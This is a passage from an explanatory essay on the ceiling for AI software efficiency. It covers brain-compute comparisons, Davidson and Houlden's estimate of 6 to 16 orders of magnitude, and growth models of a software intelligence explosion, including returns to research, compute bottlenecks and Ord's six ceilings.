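By contrast, developers can improve their data without buying more chips for the final training run, and AI systems could automate much of the work of testing which data helps. But Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same set of web pages, which limits the gains from better selection. Developers could collect new data or have models write it, but that takes time or computation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI progress without stopping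 it from accelerating.

Scale dependence also means that an algorithm's distance from the theoretical ceiling depends on the size of the training run. On the smallest runs, a transformer was 8 times more efficient than an LSTM, so the LSTM was at least 8 times less efficient than the best possible method. On a 2023-sized run, it would have been hundreds of times less efficient, if the scaling curves hold.

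### Does this support Hanson?

In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggested that better hardware leads to better algorithms, either because researchers can try more ideas or because some known algorithms only work on larger machines.

The second is close to what Gundlach's team found. After 2017, developers could get increasing gains from the transformer just by using more computation. But Hanson meant algorithms with too much overhead to be useful on small machines. The transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparisons, at about $10^{15}$ operations, so it would have been worth using on much older computers.

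There is less evidence for the first. Tillman argues that larger computers make good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold on current hardware, and researchers could hardly miss it. A sixfold advantage on a small machine is easier to overlook, especially if people have spent years tuning the older method. This is plausible, but Gundlach's experiments measured the performance of known methods at different scales, so they can't show what researchers would have discovered with smaller computers.

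Hanson's prediction that algorithms will improve more slowly when hardware does would hold under either explanation, at least for gains measured against an old method. They differ on whether discoveries would slow down too. Epoch AI's analyst suggests studying how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute, which would test this directly.

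## Estimates that use the human brain as a yardstick

The human brain offers more direct evidence of how much AI software can still improve than the record of AI training does. That record shows only how inefficient older methods were. A brain learns to do research or run a company with a finite amount of computation. If an AI needs far more to reach the same ability, its software is less efficient than the best possible by at least that ratio, provided its chips could do the brain's work with the same amount of computation. On that assumption, the best possible software is at least as efficient as the brain, and it could be more efficient because a better design may exist.

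### Counting the brain's operations

Researchers usually estimate the brain's computation from its synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from figures by Joe Carlsmith. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each signal, so a computer would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second to match the brain. Byrnes thinks 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second is more than enough.

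In a report published by Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith notes that his most plausible estimates fall within the range of existing machines, from a $10,000 Nvidia chip to a $1 billion supercomputer. Other estimates are much higher, and *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses one of 10<sup>21</sup>.

Byrnes prefers a low number because an AI needs to run the brain's algorithm, not simulate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer struggled to run a perfect imitation of a 1990 Nintendo console on a 3 GHz computer, though the console itself ran at about 3 MHz. Good-enough imitations had worked on 25 MHz computers. Byrnes would therefore divide the computation needed to simulate neurons by perhaps 100, but he doesn't justify that number.

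Chips also have a disadvantage. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a graphics chip reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers, while few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), the engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> scattered operations per second are equivalent to perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> of the kind chips do best, which would cancel all of Byrnes's saving.

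### Davidson and Houlden's calculation

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so these estimates imply that thirty years of human learning takes 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations. In their work for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use 10<sup>24</sup>. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, and that once trained it will get as much out of each operation as a human expert. On these assumptions, human learning is 10,000 times more efficient than the AI's training. Since both training figures are uncertain, they put the gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

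At the highest brain estimate, a lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations. The AI, trained with 10<sup>28</sup>, would then already be 100 times more efficient than a person, and the comparison would show no room for improvement. The estimated room for improvement also depends on how wasteful the first such AI is. If developers needed 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train it instead of 10<sup>28</sup>, the estimate would grow by a factor of 100, though the best possible program would be the same.

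Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Improvement | Estimated gain | Orders of magnitude at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 | 5 |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 2.5 |
| No biological limits on the algorithm | 3 to 100 | 2 |
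| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 1.5 |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| **All seven multiplied** | **7,290 to 90 trillion** | **14** |

Some of these ranges have a concrete basis. An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on relevant learning, which gives the factor of 3 for relevance. Brain signals are slow, and a synapse can adjust only in response to what happens nearby, while an AI's training method can adjust the whole network at once. The genome limits the complexity of the brain's learning algorithm to about a billion bits. Davidson and Houlden say that other ranges are mostly guesswork, and that for two of the algorithmic factors it is hard to know how big the gain will be.

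The product is about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They thought 14 seemed extremely high and feared they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives their total of 6 to 16.

### What carries the result

The amount of data matters most. It accounts for 5 of the 14 orders of magnitude at the high end, and 4 of the 10 orders between the low and high ends. The other six factors multiply to between 3 and 9 orders.

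This factor comes from 2022 research on how to split computation between model size and data, which suggests training a transformer on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. If it takes in one data point per second, it gets only 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. By the transformer rule, a much smaller brain with much more experience could do equally well. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that such a brain would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

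Taken literally, this means about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations could train a model as good as a human brain. That is only three times what Patel and Han used for the small models in their experiments on training data, and models of that size are nowhere near human level. A brain evidently learns much more from each piece of data than a transformer does. If so, the brain is less limited by data than the transformer rule implies, and the gain from more data could be much smaller than 4.5 orders of magnitude.

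Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule. They also argue that evolution could never have given the brain the ideal amount of data, because animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. This makes some gain likely but is little help in estimating its size. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell describes the same difference as a trade-off in which developers can use the same computation to train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model 100 times smaller for far longer. GPT-4, which he thought might have trained on 1,000 lifetimes of text, could recall far more facts than any person but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems.

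The low end of the estimate depends on the minimum gain of 3 assigned to six of the seven factors. Together, these six gains multiply to 729. If each were 2 instead, they would multiply to 64, and the low end would fall from 4 orders of magnitude to just under 3. No measurement distinguishes a minimum of 3 from a minimum of 2 for any of the six factors.

Multiplying the gains also assumes that they are independent, but several seem to overlap. People who differ in intelligence presumably differ partly in how well their brains learn, so combining the best human variations overlaps with improving the learning algorithm. The gains from more data and from more relevant data also overlap, because having far more data includes having more that is relevant. Better communication between minds mainly helps teams and may not make any one AI learn more efficiently.

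When improvements to language models were measured together, their combined gain was also smaller than the product of their separate gains. In Gundlach's experiments, it was about two-thirds as many orders of magnitude as the separate tests predicted. The same reduction would turn 4 to 14 orders of magnitude into roughly 2.6 to 9.4. The proportion need not be the same here, but double counting should lower both ends of the range, and Davidson and Houlden lowered only the top. However, they think the true gains from a better algorithm and from removing biological limits could exceed their highest figures.

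Their range covers gains in capability and can't apply to cuts in training computation. Sixteen orders of magnitude below 10<sup>28</sup> is 10<sup>12</sup> operations, which a gaming graphics card can do in about a hundredth of a second.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought's earlier note on physical limits gives about 12 orders of magnitude for software. It extrapolates from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to assume that GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, which would make it 5 orders less efficient than a human learner. It then adds Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders for improvement beyond human efficiency, for a total of 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint. The 12 is not independent support for the 6 to 16, because the two estimates use the same range beyond human efficiency and differ only in their starting points.

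William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grew nearly ten-million-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, counting hardware, training methods and improvements made after the main training. A gain of twelve orders of magnitude from software alone would be about 100,000 times as large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, partly because its software is improving so fast. They estimate that software gains threefold a year from training methods and another threefold from later improvements, though the second figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic. At ninefold a year, software would improve by 12 orders of magnitude in about 12 and a half years, but these trends don't show whether progress could continue that long. Davidson and Houlden cite the size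 of the gains as a reason to doubt their own estimate, since their largest historical example is a gain of 2 orders of magnitude over three years.

### Is the brain's software any good?

Everything beyond human efficiency depends on how well the brain works. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that its software is not even 1% efficient compared with the theoretical maximum. A skilled designer could therefore build an equally capable mind that used far less computation. He gives several reasons:

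- **Speed.** Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a person who recognises something at a glance does it in about 100 consecutive steps. A chip can do a billion steps in a row each second. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but many slow machines often can't imitate a fast one, because each step may need the result of the last.
- **Precision.** Synapses are noisy. A circuit that adds numbers exactly would need more synapses than transistors.
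- **Age.** Evolution has had 1.5 billion years to perfect ATP synthase, the molecule that makes fuel for cells, and it wastes almost no energy. Brains use about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for their computation. The software for general intelligence is much newer than neurons, so Yudkowsky expects it to be worse still.

None of these reasons leads to a figure of 1%. The argument from age starts from the brain's energy use, but a brain could waste energy on every signal and still run an excellent algorithm. Yudkowsky relies on his general knowledge of biology here and dismisses the idea of a nearly optimal brain as a "what-if" not worth much thought.

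Cannell thinks the brain's hardware and software are both close to a practical optimum, meaning that engineers couldn't greatly improve the brain in one respect without making it worse in another, such as size, speed or reliability. He estimates that it performs 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second on about 10 watts. If it ran at the same speed on a million times less power, each operation would use about one electronvolt, which he considers too little for any ordinary computer to work reliably.

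Even if Cannell is right about energy, his claim has little bearing on algorithmic efficiency, because rewriting a program doesn't change how much energy the chip needs for each operation. Critics made this point to him.

His reply about speed is more relevant. A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and a serial program, which does one thing at a time, leaves nearly all of them idle. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the chip could do tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of simple operations in parallel in the time such a program takes for one step. A serial program would have to need that many times fewer operations to match a parallel one's speed. For some tasks it does, as binary search shows, but the AI systems that work best are highly parallel, as brains are.

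Cannell's main argument about software is that a radically better design, if one exists, must be very hard to find, because separate searches found the same answer. Over hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, evolution arrived at similar circuits for intelligence in distantly related animals, and human researchers then arrived at neural networks too. He compares this to video games, where programmers quickly found nearly everything that each new generation of hardware could do, and writes that no engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari.

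The searches were less independent than this suggests. Evolution had to build every brain out of cells, and researchers partly copied the brain. Separate searches can also reach similar results because they all missed the same improvements. Linear programming software became tens of thousands of times faster after the mid-1980s, when people thought it had improved about as much as it could.

Critics also complained that Cannell's evidence on software is weak outside vision. For vision, he could argue that the brain recognises images in close to the fewest possible steps, but he had no comparable argument for reasoning. Cannell granted that this part of his case was less quantitative, but pointed to his record of predictions. He had expected simple neural networks to become far more capable with more computation, and they did. That success shows that the method works, but it doesn't rule out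 a much better one. Training software has also improved severalfold a year since he wrote, so the methods of 2023 were not at the limit. But he expected some further improvement, and his main claim was that a *sudden* gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely. This claim concerns the speed of improvement and the practical ceiling, and he says explicitly that the brain is not perfectly optimised for intelligence.

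Even if Cannell were right about the brain, existing AI could still be very inefficient. Byrnes sees little waste in the brain's design, perhaps a factor of two for jobs such as smell that an AI doesn't need. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. He guesses that this algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks nearly all the possible improvement would come from matching the brain's efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden think more of it would come from surpassing the brain.

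How efficient the brain looks also depends on the task. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Christiano's observation that a computer needs much less than an insect's brain to beat any human at chess. As a rough check, Byrnes notes that a superhuman chess network can have fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. So at chess, the human brain is many orders of magnitude from the best possible. Cannell would answer that chess and Go are so simple that a large brain is mostly wasted on them, and that the programs that mastered Go practised on far more games than any person could play. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

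### Could a 1980s computer run a human-level mind?

In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how much better software could get on existing hardware. On the theoretical limit, Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent programmer could probably get human-level intelligence, at human speed, out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though he added "or maybe not, I don't know". On the practical limit for human programmers, he wouldn't be surprised if progress levelled off, after a hundred or a thousand years of work, with human-level intelligence still needing a home computer from 1995.

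One critic tried to refute the claim about the 286 by calculating that it would be too slow to catch a ball. A small black-and-white image has 76,800 pixels, and a common method of finding objects takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, or about 180 clock cycles. At 12.5 million cycles per second, the processor needs 1.1 seconds for each image. The program needs at least three images to work out where the ball is going, which takes about 3.3 seconds, and the ball lands before then.

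A programmer who had worked on computer vision replied that nobody would do it that way. The program could look at one pixel in 16, which by the same arithmetic takes about 0.07 seconds, and then track only the small region around the ball. People don't see their whole surroundings sharply either. To rule out the 286, the critic would have to find a limit that applies to every method, not just one.

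Memory is a better basis for such a limit. A program can often replace slow steps with faster ones, but it can't store more information than the machine holds. Byrnes notes that a 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind with so little stored knowledge to match a person, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge as needed.

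*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* applies this reasoning to smaller machines. A Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, has 64 kibibytes of memory, or 65,536 bytes. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, so a person's vocabulary of about 20,000 words wouldn't fit without compression, let alone the meanings. Even 512 kibibytes would hold only about 5,000 words if the program described each with 100 one-byte numbers, a modest amount by the standards of language models. The essay ranks several machines by whether they could run a dangerously capable AI:

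| Machine | Memory | Operations per second | Could it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25,000 | Almost certainly not |
| Cray-1 (1975 supercomputer) | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably not by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60,000 trillion | Almost certainly |

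The machines at the two ends differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion. The reason given for the Cray-1 is that people have had computers like it for half a century without building such an AI. This is evidence about what human programmers can find, but it doesn't show what the best possible program could do, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim about a superintelligent programmer.

A proof that a mind cannot fit in a 286's memory would have to count the knowledge a task requires. The 286's 16 megabytes hold about 134 million bits, so a mind would not fit if it had to know more than 134 million yes-or-no facts, none of which it could work out from the others. At an assumed 100 bits of meaning per word, a vocabulary of 20,000 words takes only 250,000 bytes. This is too much for a Commodore 64 but a small fraction of a 286's memory, so the proof would need a much more demanding test than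 vocabulary. It would also have to exclude a hard disk, which acts as slow extra memory.

The brain gives only a rough idea of how much memory human-level work needs. Byrnes argues that a person has learned at most about 100 billion bits, some 750 times the 16 megabytes a 286 processor can address. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at 10 terabytes, 800 times Byrnes's figure. Both numbers describe what a brain can hold. Human-level work may need much less, since someone could forget most of their childhood and still be a good engineer, but nobody has shown that 16 megabytes is enough.

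Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on the software, a single gaming PC from 2023 could run an AI as capable as von Neumann at human speed. The PC's graphics card does about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and its 24 gigabytes of memory would hold all 100 billion bits. The 108 people who had answered a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-level AI to need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second five years after its first demonstration, more than 3,000 times what the card can do. Byrnes suspects that they were picturing a scaled-up language model, whereas he assumes that someone will first discover a better algorithm.

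## What growth models predict when software has a ceiling

Several researchers have modelled how fast software would improve if AI did the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. The modeller assumes a ceiling on efficiency and chooses how far away it is and how progress slows on the way there, so the results aren't evidence that a ceiling exists or of where it lies. The models are mainly useful for showing when a distant ceiling would begin to matter and which other limits might come first.

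### Returns to software research

Most of these models depend on the returns to software research, written $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why $r$ matters with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month.

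Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the example becomes infinite. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate on fixed hardware.

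Research gets harder in both the fizzle and the explosion. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the work needed for the next doubling may grow by more or less than a factor of two. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers share it, so it takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long. The doublings get shorter if $r$ is above 1, take the same time if $r$ is exactly 1, and get longer if $r$ is below 1. In the example, $r$ is about 0.63 for the fizzle and about 1.71 for the explosion.

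Progress can still be fast for a while when $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times more efficient in the first ten months.

Past estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts $r$ at about 1.9 for language models. All these estimates describe past research, so a value above 1 doesn't show how long good returns will last. Linear programming software, for example, hardly improved for more than a decade after 2004.

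### How Davidson and Houlden bring in the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets developers build more capable AI.
- They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training.
- They cut it to 3, because the compute available for experiments would stop growing.
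- They cut it to 1.7 to allow for scale dependence.
- They cut it to 1.2, because they expect returns to have worsened by 2030.

The result depends largely on these adjustments. $r$ would be about 4 with only the two increases and about 0.4 with only the three cuts. The estimated range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that soon fizzles out and a long explosion.

Their model then makes $r$ fall by an equal amount each time software efficiency doubles, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is $N$ doublings away and $r$ starts at $r_0$, then after $n$ doublings

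$$r_n = r_0\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right).$$

Progress accelerates until $r_n$ falls to 1. Setting $r_n = 1$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{n}{N} = 1-\frac{1}{r_0}.$$

For their median $r$ of 1.2, acceleration ends after one-sixth of the doublings. They estimated from a comparison with human learning that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If it is 11 orders away, the middle of that range, acceleration ends when software is about 70 times more efficient than at the start, and more than nine orders of magnitude remain. Acceleration lasts for half the doublings if $r$ starts at 2, and for 72% of them if it starts at 3.6.

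The acceleration is also weak in the median case. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.23 times faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. With 36 doublings to the ceiling, or about 11 orders of magnitude, the fastest doubling takes only 12% less time than the first. With 100 doublings, it takes 28% less.

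In the median case, most of the speed comes at the moment AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AIs replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software that had been doubling every three months would then double about every 11 days.

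### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for $r$, the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling and the gain from adding researchers. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year or less, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. A year of progress here means the combined effect of a year of software improvement and growth in computing power at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

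The ceiling directly affects the 20% figure. Davidson and Houlden treat one order of magnitude as one year of progress and consider every distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders equally likely. In 40% of the runs, the ceiling is therefore less than ten years of progress away, so software alone can't produce ten years of progress, however fast it improves. The three-year figure isn't limited in this way, because even the nearest ceiling leaves room for six years of progress.

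They warn that their rule for $r$ could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the ceiling if the later improvements need enormous experiments. Returns might also stay good until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. In that case, with an $r$ of 1.2, progress would keep accelerating for about ten orders of magnitude instead of 1.8.

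### Other ways to slow down

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a gentler rule. It first calculates how fast software would improve without a ceiling, and then multiplies that growth rate by

$$\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_0},$$

where $S$ is software efficiency, $S_0$ is its starting value and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling. The fraction starts at 1 and falls to zero. If the ceiling is four orders of magnitude away, software that has improved by two orders grows at half the rate it otherwise would.

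Ord describes a third possibility, the logistic curve, which biologists use for populations that run out of room. It multiplies the growth rate without a limit by $1-S/S_{\max}$. When $S$ is one-tenth of the maximum, growth is still 90% as fast as it would be without a limit, so nearly all the slowdown comes in the last factor of ten.

The predictions depend heavily on the choice of rule. The table compares all three rules in the same feedback loop, with $r$ starting at 1.2 and a ceiling 36 doublings away. It shows how long the next doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the first one took.

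| Doublings completed | Davidson and Houlden's rule | *GATE*'s rule | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 27 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 600 | 3.0 | 0.35 |

Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, software almost stops improving well below the ceiling. If the first doubling took 11 days, then after 32 doublings the next would take about 18 years. Under the logistic curve, progress is still accelerating at that point. Nobody has evidence that favours one of these rules over the others, and measurements from the first few doublings would hardly distinguish them.

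*GATE* also assumes a much lower ceiling. Its table of settings gives a default of 10,000 times the efficiency of software at the start of 2025, with a range from 50 to 100 million, though the accompanying text gives the default as 100,000. Epoch AI bases one argument for these values on a theorem about how many adjustable numbers a program needs to fit its data smoothly. From this, it estimates that a program could learn to label ImageNet photographs with about $10^{11}$ operations, ten orders of magnitude fewer than a leading program used. It also notes that AI training has become about four orders of magnitude more efficient since 2014 and considers another four more likely than not. This is weak evidence about a ceiling, since past gains don't show how much room is left. Epoch AI calls the setting highly speculative.

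### A shortage of experiments

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a software explosion would probably fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips, so on fixed hardware a growing number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for computer time. This argument doesn't depend on how good software can get.

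How soon this happens depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from American manufacturing, where workers and machines can replace each other only to a limited extent. They also point out that AI software and the computing power for AI experiments have both advanced unusually fast, each by about three- to fourfold a year.

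Davidson tries to reconstruct the calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is the compute for experiments and $L$ is research labour, all set to 1 today. If labour can't fully replace compute, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero as $L$ grows without limit, and $Y$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$. The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which gives a maximum of 5.7. Even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, and progress would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

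The maximum is very sensitive to $\rho$. At −0.2 it is 32, at −0.15 it is about 100, and at zero there is none. Davidson thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and zero, for several reasons:

- Economists measured it where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude.
- The estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones.
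- When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that an explosion is less likely if the most important advances show their benefits only at large scale. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet software kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend only on the largest experiments. But total compute for experiments grew throughout those years, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if that compute stopped growing.

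Direct estimates of how well labour and compute can substitute for each other are inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) range from no substitutability to good substitutability. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

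The two sides are closer on acceleration than they first appear. Erdil and Barnett expect it to end within one order of magnitude, and in Davidson and Houlden's median case it ends after 1.8. But Davidson and Houlden start with a much larger speed-up and expect progress to stay fast for several orders of magnitude.

### Six ceilings and a speed limit

"The ceiling" could also mean several different things. Ord lists six levels at which a self-improving AI might stop:

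1. The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner may be unable to predict some chaotic systems.
2. The most intelligence that the available resources allow. The solar system has one star, and an AI could expand beyond it only slowly.
3. The limits of the type of hardware. The best silicon chip may be far below what physics permits.
4. The limits of the type of algorithm. The best neural network may be far below the best program for the same chips.
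5. The limits of the training data, which contain little about skills that people can't put into words.
6. Limits in the starting system, which might stop it from improving before it reaches any of the others.

On fixed hardware, limits on the type of algorithm, the data and the starting system can all keep the practical ceiling below the theoretical one. This helps explain why the models' numbers differ so much. *GATE*'s maximum applies only to deep learning, so it belongs with the fourth item, while Davidson and Houlden include gains from entirely different learning algorithms. Ord also notes that two intelligence explosions may end at different levels if they run into different limits.

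Ord thinks speed may reach a limit before efficiency does. An AI can't build on an improvement until it has designed it, tested it and, in many cases, trained a new model. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software tools around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new way of making chips. The shortest cycles change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

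Suppose each cycle doubles efficiency and halves the length of the next cycle. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the remaining cycles fit into the next six months, so efficiency becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose no cycle can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and after that efficiency doubles once a month. Efficiency still grows about 4,000-fold a year, but the growth rate has stopped rising. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude above the starting point, the minimum cycle length stops the acceleration far below it, after only a 32-fold improvement.

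Ord therefore expects progress during an explosion to accelerate at first, as AI takes over more of the research and the cycles get shorter. He expects it then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally to level off near a ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden tested one version of this problem by assuming that each time software progress doubles in speed, training runs must become half as long, which uses up some of the efficiency gains. Their results hardly changed. But this version lets training runs shrink indefinitely, so it doesn't include the minimum that Ord has in mind. For example, making the whole cycle 20 times faster would mean cutting a 90-day training run to four and a half days.

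### Efficiency and capability together

Davidson and Houlden's loop starts when AI can do all of AI research. Tadepalli models the earlier period, when people still do part of it, and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

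Greater efficiency isn't enough, because people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. With Tadepalli's main settings, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power can raise research output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. Greater capability isn't enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

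In symbols, the level of AI technology $A$ grows at the rate

$$\dot A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where $R$ is research output and $\delta$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When $A$ rises by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$%. Finally, $\sigma$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. An explosion occurs only if

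$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta.$$

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right side gives two versions of $r$, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must be above 1.

Tadepalli gets 1.07 for efficiency, because software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than research staff at about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He also attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software, and together these estimates give a value of 3.45.

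Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency version of $r$ was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and it is also harder to measure. One of his four sources counts only gains that don't depend on scale and finds that efficiency grew by 9% a year. Used alone, that figure would lower the efficiency version of $r$ to about 0.1 and rule out an explosion. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so his results don't address Erdil and Barnett's argument.

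Tadepalli's model has no ceiling on software. Its returns never worsen, so if both conditions hold, $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, his efficiency value of 1.07 would mean the acceleration ends after about 7% of the doublings to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, software would be only about five times more efficient by then.
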